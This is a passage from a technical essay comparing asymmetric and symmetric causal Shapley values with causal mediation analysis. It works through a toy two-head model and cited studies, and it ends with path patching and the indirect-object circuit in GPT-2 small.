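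Also, the later input receives all the credit, even though the method is meant to favour root causes. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, trace this to how the method assigns interactions. The earlier of two features receives credit for any information about the output that they share, as intended, but the later one receives credit for any information that only the two together provide. In a model that multiplies two independent features with mean 0, for example, knowing the first feature alone doesn't change the expected product, so the second receives all the credit.

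Kelen and colleagues found such a surplus in data on violent crime in US communities. The share of residents aged 12 to 29 explained 7.58% of the variance in crime, and the share of men who had never married explained 9.22%. Together they explained 22.70%, although they are highly correlated and might seem redundant. If age comes first, the marriage variable receives 15.12 percentage points, more than the 9.22 it explains alone (own calculation).

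The proposed remedy is to use generalised additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature and so exclude most of these interactions. With such a model, the two variables together explained only 10.83% of the variance. This helps an analyst who can choose the model, but not one who must explain an existing model that contains interactions.

The problem doesn't arise in the running example because B only copies A. Once A is set, B is known exactly, so the credit for the interaction 2AB goes to A. If B also varied independently of A, part of that credit could go to B even when A comes first.

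### Whether to use symmetric or asymmetric values

Heskes and colleagues regard both the symmetric and asymmetric versions of causal Shapley values as defensible. They cite research finding that people explain events by comparing what happened with a more normal alternative. For the symmetric version, they cite a theory going back to the philosopher David Lewis, in which people judge causes by considering different possible scenarios, which here correspond to the different orders of arrival. For the asymmetric version, they cite work by the psychologist Barbara Spellman suggesting that people mainly credit or blame the first cause in a chain of events over time. Heskes and colleagues suggest using asymmetric values where the order in time is clear, and symmetric ones where the causal graph may be wrong.

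Medical prediction offers a practical argument for asymmetry. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, studied relapse in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Researchers often measure genes' importance by adding them to a model that already includes clinical variables such as tumour stage. The improvement is often small, but genes may affect the outcome through tumour stage, so the model may already contain much of their influence. Placing genes before tumour stage gives them credit for this indirect effect. Van de Wiel and colleagues show that with only these two features, the genes' asymmetric share includes the mediated effect, just as in standard mediation analysis.

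Asymmetric values can also take less computation, because the analyst needs only the coalitions that occur in admissible orders. In a mobile network dataset with ten groups of features, Kelen and colleagues needed 62 coalitions instead of all 1,024 (2^10, own calculation).

Frye and colleagues, however, warn that incorrect causal knowledge would cancel the benefits of their method, and they advise having an expert check that knowledge. *cc-Shapley* (2026) objects to a modified form of asymmetric values because, in that form, a mediator changes a feature's relevance when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, but not when the features cause the outcome.

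In a chain, the asymmetric version credits a root cause for everything that follows from it and each later feature only for what it adds, so it suits someone looking for the origin of a result. The symmetric version also credits mediators for the effects they have when set separately, which suits someone who could intervene at any point in the chain. When features interact strongly, however, the asymmetric version can give the credit to the later feature, so an analyst should check for interactions before using it to find root causes.

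### Bike rentals on two days near 13 °C

Heskes and colleagues applied these versions to data on bike rentals from 2011 and 2012 in Washington, D.C. They trained a model made of many decision trees on 80% of the days and explained its predictions for the rest. The October and December days compared earlier had almost the same temperature and predicted rentals, but both were fairly low for October and high for December.

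The marginal version gave almost all the credit to temperature, while the asymmetric version gave most of it to the time of year. The symmetric causal version fell between the two. The asymmetric conditional and asymmetric causal values were almost identical, so in this case the choice of orders mattered much more than the choice between observing and intervening.

The choice between marginal and symmetric causal values mattered less in a second application, predicting dementia and mild cognitive impairment. The features depended only weakly on one another, and the two methods gave similar shares. Asymmetric causal values still put more emphasis on APOE4, a genetic risk factor that affects the level of a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease.

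The bike example illustrates the method but doesn't validate it. No independent measurement shows how much credit the season should get for a day's rentals, and Heskes and colleagues preferred the symmetric causal explanation because it seemed sensible to them. They left it to later user studies to test whether these explanations meet practitioners' needs. Analysts can now vary the causal assumptions with *shapr* (2025), a software package that computes both causal and asymmetric values and uses the same bike data in its examples.

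### A robot arm and a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) applied symmetric causal Shapley values to a robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. A neural network trained by trial and error controls the arm. Its eight inputs are three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs move the three joints and open or close the gripper.

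The joint angles determine where the gripper is, and the gripper can move the lever. Remman and colleagues therefore put the joint angles before the distances and gripper opening in the causal order, and put the lever angle last. They compared causal with marginal Shapley values at three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever.

The causal version generally gave more credit to the joint angles than the marginal version did, and less to the distances. The formulas predict this shift because the joint angles affect the distances, so the causal version gives the angles part of the credit for what the network does with the distances. During the pull, the two distances made up more than half of the total size of the marginal values for three of the four outputs.

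For the grasp, the lever's current angle was the most important input under the marginal version and the least important overall under the causal one. Remman and colleagues call this curious, since the arm needs the lever's position to grasp it. They suggest that the causal version moved some of the lever angle's credit to inputs earlier in the order. In the running example, B likewise loses credit to A under the causal version.

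The researchers conclude that causal values can match human intuition better, mainly because the network controls the joint angles, so they ought to matter. But the joint angles gained credit partly because the researchers had placed them early in the order, and the study didn't test the explanations on users. The software also required some links that the researchers knew were absent. It treated the joint angles as affecting the gripper opening, and it required a place in the order for the target angle, which affects no other input. The target angle received about the same credit under both versions, which suggests that its false links did little harm here.

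## How the split differs from causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists and social scientists use, also divides effects into direct and indirect parts. It measures how much of a single cause's effect passes through a mediator, but gives the mediator no credit of its own. With causal Shapley values, the mediator is usually a player too, and is assigned part of the credit that mediation analysis would give to the cause.

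### Four effects of one cause

James Robins and Sander Greenland proposed a definition of the direct effect in 1992, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. For example, the direct effect of giving up smoking on heart attacks is the part that does not go through high blood pressure. Their definition compares a person's outcomes with and without giving up smoking, while holding blood pressure at the level it would have had if the person had kept smoking.

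We can write this for the two-head model, y = A + 4B + 2AB, in which head B copies head A. Let B(a) be the value B takes when a researcher sets A to a, and let Y(a, b) be the output when the researcher sets A to a and B to b. Statisticians call these quantities potential outcomes. Y(1, B(0)), for example, is the output when A has its clean value and B has the value it would take if A were corrupted. Four comparisons are possible (own calculation):

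| Effect of A | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | Y(1, B(0)) − Y(0, B(0)) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Total direct | Y(1, B(1)) − Y(0, B(1)) | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Pure indirect | Y(0, B(1)) − Y(0, B(0)) | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Total indirect | Y(1, B(1)) − Y(1, B(0)) | 7 − 1 = 6 |

An effect is pure if the other route stays at its corrupted value, and total if the other route stays at its clean value. To get the whole change of 7, we have to add the pure effect of one route to the total effect of the other, either as 1 + 6 or as 3 + 4. The two pure effects add up to 5 because they omit the 2 units from the interaction term 2AB, while the two total effects add up to 9 because they count those units twice. De Stavola (2014), in *Multiple Mediators*, presents the two valid sums as two ways of assigning this interaction.

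The interaction can also be a separate term. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, showed that what researchers often call the indirect effect is the sum of a pure indirect effect and a "mediated interaction". Here, the pure direct effect is 1 unit, the pure indirect effect is 4 and the mediated interaction is 2.

An interaction can also account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so both pure effects are zero even though the drug works.

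VanderWeele later separated a fourth component, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls the reference interaction. It appears when the mediator is partly active before the cause changes. Suppose B had the value ½ in the corrupted run. The pure direct effect of A would then be 2, with 1 unit from A alone and 1 from its interaction with B (own calculation). A pure direct effect can therefore include interaction.

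### Which effects are "natural"

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl calls the pure direct effect the "natural direct effect" and the pure indirect effect the "natural indirect effect". In the running example, these are 1 and 4, so they don't add up to the total effect.

Pearl's theorem for the total effect also uses the reverse change. To find the indirect effect of changing A from 1 back to 0, we keep A at 1 and set B to 0, the value it takes when A is 0. The output falls from 7 to 1, so the natural indirect effect is −6. Subtracting this from the natural direct effect of the forward change gives the total effect, 1 − (−6) = 7 (own calculation). The total indirect effect is therefore the pure indirect effect of the reverse change with its sign switched. In a linear model, the indirect effects of the forward and reverse changes have the same size, so the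 pure and total indirect effects are equal.

Other authors use "natural" more widely. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* applies it to all four effects and adds "pure" or "total" to tell them apart. A "natural indirect effect" reported for the running example could therefore be 4 or 6, and the reader needs the formula to know which.

### The two methods match when the cause comes first

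Suppose the cause arrives first. Let x* be its baseline value, x its actual value, and M everything else in the model that feeds the output. The three outputs in the causal Shapley split are then (own calculation):

1. Before the cause arrives: Y(x*, M(x*))
2. With its value inserted: Y(x, M(x*))
3. After the later players respond: Y(x, M(x))

The direct part is output 2 minus output 1, which is by definition the pure direct effect, and the indirect part is output 3 minus output 2, which is by definition the total indirect effect. With A first, the direct part is therefore 1 and the indirect part is 6, including the 2 units of interaction.

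Tabular data have no single baseline value. In the bike records, for example, the season differs between days. The proof still works if we apply it to each day separately. In output 2, the analyst enters "winter" but keeps each day's actual temperature, which that day's own season produced. Averaging over the days gives the average pure direct effect and the average total indirect effect, with each day's own season as the baseline (own calculation). If cold weather deters more cyclists in winter than in other seasons, the additional loss of rentals counts as part of the indirect effect.

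The split also matches mediation analysis when other players arrive before the cause, as long as none of them is a mediator. With those players held at their actual values, the cause's contribution again splits into a pure direct effect and a total indirect effect. In asymmetric Shapley values, every mediator arrives after the cause, so the direct and indirect parts are averages of these two effects over the different sets of players that arrive before the cause (own calculation).

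The study of colorectal cancer by van de Wiel and colleagues contains a case of this match, in which genes affect relapse partly through tumour stage. Suppose the model's prediction is βg + γd, where g is the gene score and d the tumour stage, both with mean 0. If the expected tumour stage for a given gene score is αg, the asymmetric share of the genes is

φ(genes) = βg + αγg.

This is the total effect of the genes, the sum of a direct part, βg, and an indirect part, αγg (own calculation). Van de Wiel and colleagues use conditional averages instead of do(), which makes no difference here unless a hidden cause affects both the genes and the tumour stage.

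Adding age as a third feature complicates the result. If age may vary with both genes and tumour stage but has no fixed place in the order, it comes before the genes in one of the three admissible orders. In that order, age can be credited with information it shares with the genes, so the genes' share need not equal their total effect, although van de Wiel and colleagues report that the genes are still credited with part of the effect of tumour stage.

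### Why averaging over all orders breaks the match

Symmetric causal Shapley values include the orders in which the mediator comes before the cause, and in those orders the cause has no indirect part. For one cause and one mediator, we can write the result for effects of any strength (own calculation). Let D be the pure direct effect, I the pure indirect effect and X the mediated interaction, and assume that the mediator takes its clean value when the cause is clean.

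| Order | Cause, direct | Cause, indirect | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first | D | I + X | 0 |
| Mediator first | D + X | 0 | I |
| Average | D + X/2 | (I + X)/2 | I/2 |
| Running example | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The average direct part, D + X/2, lies halfway between the pure and the total direct effect, so it is a reasonable compromise between 1 and 3 for someone who doesn't want to assign the whole interaction to one route. The average indirect part is half of the total indirect effect. It is smaller than both 4 and 6, so it isn't a compromise between them.

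This difference remains if we remove the interaction term, 2AB, from the model. Mediation analysis then unambiguously gives A a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 4. The symmetric causal Shapley value gives A a direct part of 1 and an indirect part of 2, and the remaining 2 units go to B (own calculation). Anyone who reads these parts as mediation effects would conclude that 67% of A's effect is indirect, when the correct figure is 80%.

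In the linear model of genes and tumour stage, the genes' symmetric share is likewise βg + ½αγg (own calculation). Van de Wiel and colleagues also ran a simulation with four features, one of which had a curved effect on the outcome. Measured by explained variance, the genes were half as important as another feature in the symmetric version and twice as important in the asymmetric one.

The split also differs from mediation analysis when the mediator varies for reasons other than the cause. When the mediator comes before the cause in the ordering, the analyst holds it at the value recorded in the case to be explained. Pearl uses the term "controlled direct effect" for the effect of a cause when the mediator is held at a chosen value. His example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of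 the drug is zero, since without treatment the patient takes no aspirin. The controlled direct effect is zero without aspirin but positive with it.

In the two-head model, the controlled direct effect at B = 1 equals the total direct effect because B always copies A. In the bike example, the temperature was 10 degrees above the yearly mean, while 8 degrees above was normal for the season. The symmetric version measures one of season's contributions at 10 degrees above the mean. The total direct effect would instead use the range of temperatures the season usually brings.

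### Causal Shapley values and average causal effects

A causal Shapley value also differs from the average causal effect, which is the usual result of a randomised experiment. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, make this point and define the effect of a feature on a network's output Ŷ as

E[Ŷ | do(X = x)] − E[Ŷ | do(X = x*)].

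In the running example, A has an effect of 7 and a causal Shapley value of 5, and B has an effect of 4 and a causal Shapley value of 2. The effects add up to 11, although the output changes by only 7, because the 4 units that pass through B count toward the effects of both heads (own calculation).

The two measures are related, however, because a player's contribution when it arrives first is its average causal effect relative to the baseline. In a symmetric Shapley value with n players, each player arrives first in 1/n of the orders, so this effect has a weight of 1/n. With two heads, head A's share is half of 7 plus half of 3. With ten features, a feature's average causal effect has a weight of only one tenth, and the other nine tenths of the weight goes to what the feature adds when at least one other feature is already set (own calculation).

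To build indirect effects into the network itself, Reddy and colleagues add connections between its inputs that follow the known causal graph, and train these connections along with the rest of the network. For example, socioeconomic status feeds into education, and both feed into predicted income. The added connections avoid the objection by Janzing and colleagues that the inputs of an ordinary network do not affect one another.

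They describe the average causal effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. But their formulas give the pure versions of both, which add up to the average causal effect only when there is no mediated interaction. In the running example, their direct and indirect effects would be 1 and 4, which leaves 2 of the 7 units unexplained (own calculation).

### When the direct and indirect effects cancel

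Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, argue that causal Shapley values improve on SHAP but still sometimes conflict with the causal structure. They also object that the method doesn't account for which causal routes were active in the case being explained.

They illustrate this kind of problem with a bank that rejects every woman without looking at her credit score but checks the scores of men. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused a loan because of her gender, since the bank never looked at her score. But a man with the same score would have failed the credit check, so changing only Alice's gender would not have changed the decision.

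In terms of mediation, gender is the cause and failing a credit check is the mediator. Take a man with bad credit as the baseline, and count a loan as 1 and a rejection as 0. The man fails the check and gets 0. Alice never faces the check and also gets 0, so the total effect is 0. A man who had not failed a check would get 1, while a woman who had failed one would get 0. The two ways of splitting the total effect give very different pictures (own calculation):

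| Split | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure direct + total indirect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total direct + pure indirect | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Only the second row shows the discrimination. Alice is denied the loan because she is a woman, and avoiding the credit check would have got her a loan if the bank had treated her as a man. The asymmetric causal Shapley split uses only the cause-first order, so it always uses the pure direct effect and would give gender a share of 0 here. The symmetric version averages over the orders, which reveals the discrimination in this case. It gives gender a direct part of −½ and gives +½ to the absence of a failed check.

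This works only if the failed check is one of the players. Suppose instead that the players are gender and credit score, half of applicants are men, and half of each gender have good credit. The average approval rate is then 1/4. Setting either of Alice's features to its actual value lowers the rate to 0, so gender and credit score each receive −1/8 (own calculation). The causal and marginal Shapley values are equal here because neither feature affects the other.

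Urbaniak and colleagues propose a different score, called probabilistic causal impact. To compute it, they change a possible cause while holding some other variables, called witnesses, at their actual values, and average over different choices of witnesses. In Alice's case, one witness is the fact that she did not fail a check. In another of their examples, where a signal passes through a mediator, using witnesses widened the gap between the scores of the mediator and its upstream cause from 0.034 to 0.133. The method needs a complete probabilistic causal model, whereas causal Shapley values need only the graph, the data and the model to be explained.

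### Whether "indirect credit" is a misleading name

Calling part of a Shapley value "indirect" is arguably misleading, because that part isn't the effect of any single intervention. Mediation effects can be interpreted that way, and Pearl describes them as what remains after someone disables a causal route. For example, if a law prevented employers from learning applicants' gender, any remaining difference in hiring would be an indirect effect through qualifications.

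We can disable routes in the running example too. If we cut the arrow from A to B, changing A raises the output by 1, which is the pure direct effect. If we instead cut the arrow from A to the output and leave the route through B, changing A raises the output by 4, which is the pure indirect effect. No such cut gives the indirect part of 3. When each head is either clean or corrupted, the model has only four possible outputs: 0, 1, 4 and 7. No two of these differ by 2, which is both A's direct part and B's share, or by 5, which is A's whole share, so we can't get these values by comparing two runs (own calculation).

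Efficiency requires the shares to add up to 7. The average causal effects of A and B add up to 11, so at least one head has to receive less than its effect. This is a good reason not to use average causal effects as shares of credit, but it doesn't explain why A's share should be an average over orders, because efficiency already holds within each order. With A first, the shares are 1, 6 and 0, which add up to 7, and each is a difference between two runs. The averaging comes from the symmetry requirement, which requires treating A and B alike before considering what they do.

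The objection therefore applies to reading the symmetric indirect part as an effect, but not to using it as a share of credit among heads. To predict what happens when one route fails, a researcher should report the mediation effects, because the share of 3 would give the wrong prediction.

### Effects of several causes at once

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, connect mediation-style comparisons with Shapley values differently. They start with the observed case and ask how the outcome would differ if a group of causes had baseline values. They use groups partly because one cause can hide another's effect. If rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, removing either one alone leaves the grass wet, but removing both does not.

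Let u be the case to be explained, u′ a baseline case, and Z a group of variables. Their natural total effect is

NTE(Z) = Y(u, with Z as in u) − Y(u, with Z as in u′).

Variables outside Z respond as they would in case u. The generalized direct effect of a further variable W is the amount it adds to the natural total effect (NTE) of Z, which is NTE(Z and W) − NTE(Z). Averaging this difference over all orders in which the variables can be added gives W's counterfactual Shapley value, and these values add up to the natural total effect of all the variables together. Lee and colleagues choose baselines by averaging over the cases that normally occur, so that an unusual cause can receive more credit than a routine one.

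In the running example, changing A to 0 in the clean run also changes B and lowers the output from 7 to 0, so the natural total effect of A, NTE(A), is 7. Changing only B to 0 lowers the output from 7 to 1, so NTE(B) is 6, the same as the total indirect effect of A. The NTE of both heads together is 7. If A comes first, A receives 7 and B receives 0. If B comes first, B receives 6 and A receives 1. Averaging over the two orders gives counterfactual Shapley values of 4 for A and 3 for B, compared with causal Shapley values of 5 and 2 (own calculation).

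The model, graph and averaging formula are the same in both cases. The shares differ because causal Shapley values are computed by adding clean values to the corrupted run, while Lee and colleagues remove clean values from the clean run. Removing B alone also removes the 2 units of interaction, but adding B alone does not produce them.

Despite its name, the "generalized direct effect" can include effects that pass through mediators. For A with no other variables in the group, it is 7, most of which goes through B. It equals the pure direct effect of 1 only when B is already in the group.

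### Cross-world assumptions

In Y(1, B(0)), A has its clean value, while B has the value it would take if A were corrupted. These two situations never occur together, which is a serious problem in medical studies. Pearl explains that measuring the natural direct effect would require testing the same patients both with and without treatment, because nobody can observe how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken without the treatment.

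A small example shows why even perfect randomised trials may not be enough (own calculation). Half of all patients take aspirin without treatment, and all of them take it with treatment. The drug cures only patients who take aspirin and have a certain gene, which half of all patients have but nobody has measured. Without the drug, no one recovers. The pure direct effect is the share of patients whom the drug would cure if they kept their usual aspirin habits:

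| How the gene and the aspirin habit are related | Pure direct effect |
|---|---|
| The same patients have both | 1/2 |
| No patient has both | 0 |
| They are independent | 1/4 |

Researchers can't distinguish these populations with any trial that assigns the drug, the aspirin or both. In each population, half of the untreated patients take aspirin and none recover, and half of the patients given both drug and aspirin recover. The populations differ in which patients would take aspirin without treatment, which researchers can't observe in the patients they treat.

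To get an answer, researchers have to make a cross-world assumption. In Pearl's version, the outcome under given values of treatment and mediator must be independent of the value the mediator would take at baseline, after taking some measured background variables into account. The two quantities belong to different hypothetical worlds. If this holds and nothing confounds the effects of treatment and mediator, the natural direct effect in a simple model is

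NDE = Σ [E(Y | x, z) − E(Y | x*, z)] P(z | x*),

where the sum runs over the values z of the mediator. In the aspirin example, this formula gives 1/4, which is correct only if the gene and the aspirin habit are independent.

Ou, He and colleagues (2026) study a different quantity in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*. Without treating race as something an experimenter could change, they estimate how much of the gap in US healthcare spending between racial groups would remain if the groups had the same distribution of income, insurance, health or other mediators. In data from 2009 and 2016, differences in socioeconomic status and health contributed most to the gaps.

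The cross-world problem doesn't arise for a transformer with known, deterministic functions. A researcher can run the model on the corrupted prompt, record B's activation, and insert it into a run in which A has its clean value. The researcher can run the same pair of prompts as often as necessary, and no unmeasured variable can change the result. The output for this combination of values is exact, although the combination may never occur in an ordinary run.

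Causal Shapley values for tabular data fall between these two cases. The model's prediction depends only on its inputs, so the analyst can enter "winter" together with a summer temperature and get an exact prediction. The analyst can therefore split the credit without a cross-world assumption, but still has to estimate how temperature responds to season. If the analyst wanted to split the do-Shapley value of a real outcome, such as customer retention, hidden differences between customers could play the role of the gene, and the assumption would be necessary again (own calculation).

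Knowing the functions is even more useful when there are several mediators. Pearl extends his definitions to any chosen set of paths. Each function receives changed values along the chosen arrows and baseline values along the others. For a cause X with mediators Z and W, this can isolate the path from X to Z to W to the outcome, even if X also affects W directly and Z affects the outcome directly. Pearl notes that data can't determine this effect even when the model has no hidden common causes. In a network with known functions, a researcher can compute it by giving each component the required inputs.

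## How path patching separates a head's direct and indirect effects

Path patching uses this control over each component's inputs to measure one route at a time.

### The four runs

The method of Wang and colleagues needs a pair of prompts, a sender and a receiver. The sender is the attention head whose influence the researcher wants to measure. The receiver is the place where that influence arrives, such as the final residual stream or the input to a later head. The clean prompt is a sentence like the one about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names. The researcher then runs the model four times:

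1. Run the corrupted prompt and record all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and record all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but give the sender its corrupted activation and freeze every other head at its clean one. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Save the value the receiver would take under these conditions.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receiver, which takes the saved value. Let everything after the receiver respond.

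The score is the change in the logit difference between the second run and the fourth, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. In the fourth run, the sender's activation is clean again, so its other routes carry their normal signal.

In the running example, y = A + 4B + 2AB, let head A be the sender and head B the receiver. The third run sets A to 0, so B would also be 0, and this value of B is saved. The fourth run returns A to 1 but gives B the saved value, and the output falls from 7 to 1. The effect through B is therefore 6. If the receiver is instead the output, the third run sets A to 0 while B stays frozen at 1. The output falls from 7 to 4, so the direct effect is 3 (own calculation). The fourth run adds nothing here, because no heads or MLPs come after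 the final residual stream.

### Choosing the receiver

When the receiver is the final residual stream, the score is the sender's direct effect on the logits. If the receiver is a later head, the score measures only the sender's effect through that head. This includes every route from that head to the logits, because the fourth run recomputes the later components.

The researcher can also choose which of the later head's three inputs to change. A head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at each position it can read from. How well the query matches each key determines how much the head attends to that position, so patching into the queries or keys tests whether the sender changes where the later head attends. The values determine what the head copies from those positions, and patching into them tests whether the sender changes that information.

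GPT-2 small has 28,512 head-to-head arrows if queries, keys and values count separately, and each arrow needs its own final run for every pair of prompts (own calculation). Wang and colleagues avoided most of these runs by starting at the output. They found the heads with the largest direct effects, made the inputs of those heads the new receivers, and repeated the search one step further back. This method can miss a head that acts only through components the search has already skipped.

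### Noising, denoising and the four mediation effects

Wang and colleagues put corrupted activations into a clean run, which is noising. The same four steps work for denoising if the two prompts trade places. In the running example, the two directions give all four effects from mediation analysis (own calculation):

| Route | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| A to the output, B frozen | 7 falls to 4: total direct effect, 3 | 0 rises to 1: pure direct effect, 1 |
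| A to B, then to the output | 7 falls to 1: total indirect effect, 6 | 0 rises to 4: pure indirect effect, 4 |

Noising gives total effects because it leaves the other route at its clean value, while denoising gives pure effects because it leaves that route at its corrupted value. To divide the 7 units into a direct and an indirect part, a researcher would have to take one part from noising and the other from denoising.

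Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a matching result for ordinary activation patching, where the prompt is the cause and the patched head is the mediator. Denoising a head gives its pure indirect effect, and noising it gives that effect plus the mediated interaction. They call the quantity from noising the "natural indirect effect", which is Pearl's name for the pure indirect effect. An earlier language-model study, *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022), paired the total indirect effect with the pure direct effect, which add up to the total effect.

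In a real transformer, noising and denoising can also differ for a reason unrelated to mediators. Suppose the output contains an extra term AC, where C is a head in the same layer as A, so A has no effect on it. Like A, C is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Noising A reduces the AC term from 1 to 0, because C keeps its clean value. Denoising A leaves the term at 0, because C keeps its corrupted value (own calculation). The gap between the two direct scores therefore reflects A's interactions with every head that differs between the prompts.

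Published studies mostly use noising, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe as the default for measuring the importance of components. Most published direct effects are therefore total direct effects, which include interactions. Choosing noising or denoising can change which heads look important. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task by both methods. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names, as in Wang and colleagues' work. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15. These figures come from activation patching, so rankings by direct effects alone might agree more or less closely.

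Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the high correlation for swapped names to the similarity of the two prompts. Symmetry could also contribute, because when both sentences have a right answer, noising the first is the same experiment as denoising the second. If every sentence in the dataset serves in both roles, the average noising and denoising scores must be equal, no matter how strongly the heads interact (own calculation).

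### "Direct" depends on what is frozen

Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads but let the MLPs recompute, so the direct effects they measured include paths from a head through MLPs to the output. They focused on heads because only heads move information between positions.

Suppose an MLP computes the term 2AB in the running example. If the MLP recomputes after A changes, noising A gives a direct effect of 3. If the researcher also freezes the MLP at its clean output of 2, the output falls only from 7 to 6, so the direct effect is 1. Denoising with the MLP frozen at 0 also gives 1. The two directions agree under this stricter definition because the interaction is now assigned to the MLP (own calculation). *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses the stricter definition, in which the direct effect travels only along the direct path from the changed component to the output, and the indirect effect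 includes every other path.

MLPs matter on the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues found that removing the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing any other MLP on its own had little effect, but removing all the others together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. These experiments make it risky to assume that little of each head's direct effect passes through MLPs, though they don't measure how much does.

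Some later studies may freeze fewer heads. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) scores pairs of heads by corrupting the first, recording the second head's response, and inserting that response into a clean run. As written, its formula lets the heads between the two change, so a pair's score would include the first head's indirect effects on the second.

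### Testing a claim about a set of paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised the method to test claims about many paths at once. In this framework, a hypothesis is a claim that only certain paths from the input to the output matter. To test it, the researcher feeds a different input into all the other paths and checks whether the output changes.

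The difficulty is that paths share components, and a head can't be clean for one path and corrupted for another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore rewrite the graph. Wherever several later components use the same output, they copy the part of the graph that produced it, until every path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream, the original function is

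G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x,

and the rewritten one is

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

The two are equal when all four inputs are x. Changing only x₃ tests the path that runs through both layers.

The running example has four paths if an MLP computes the last term, because A reaches both the output and the MLP, each time directly and through B. Since B copies A, the rewritten model is

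y = A₁ + 4A₂ + 2A₃A₄,

where A₂ and A₄ are the copies that pass through B. Corrupting A₁ and A₃ lowers the output from 7 to 4, which is the total direct effect from before. Corrupting A₂ and A₄ lowers it to 1, which is the total indirect effect (own calculation).

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by its average unexplained effect, which is how far the output moves when the supposedly unimportant paths receive the other input. They compare this with the average total effect, which is how far the output moves when every path receives the other input:

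proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect).

The hypothesis that only the paths through B matter leaves 3 of the 7 units unexplained and scores 57%. The hypothesis that only the direct paths matter leaves 6 unexplained and scores 14%. Together the two hypotheses cover every path, but their scores add up to only 71% (own calculation).

In one experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of how models perform induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, the model predicts "athan". In this account, a head in an early layer records at each token which token came before it, and a later "induction head" uses these records to find what followed the earlier "N". They listed the paths this account implies in a two-layer model without MLPs. These paths explained 28.2% of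 the effect of the two induction heads. This share rose to 48.6% when they added paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, and to 55.2% when they allowed matches on up to three recent tokens. One of the induction heads also seemed to promote words that tend to recur, regardless of what came before them, and adding paths for this raised the share to 73.5%.

A high score means the listed paths are sufficient to reproduce the behaviour, but the list may leave out others that contribute. Suppose a majority vote of five identical heads determines the output. Any three of them explain 100% of the behaviour, so the best short hypothesis omits two heads that contribute as much as the other three. A symmetric Shapley value would give each of the five an equal share (own calculation).

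Corrupting the unimportant paths also tests more of a circuit than restoring the important ones. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. A researcher can restore the answer in a corrupted run by repairing just two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. To keep the answer while corrupting everything else, the researcher must also leave the connection from the head to the neuron clean.

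### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues found these main groups of heads:

| Group | Heads | Receiver that revealed them |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Final residual stream |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Final residual stream |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Queries of the name movers |
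| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L3H0 | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L6H9 | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Keys of the induction heads |

The name movers produce the answer by attending to the correct name, "Mary" in the example, and copying it to the output. On average, they give that name 59% of their attention. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated each head's output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

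The negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the score of the name they attend to. McDougall and colleagues later studied L10H7. The two heads considerably reduce the model's preference for the right answer. In a version of the model reduced to the circuit, the logit difference was 3.13 without L11H10, 3.27 without L10H7, and 4.07 without either.

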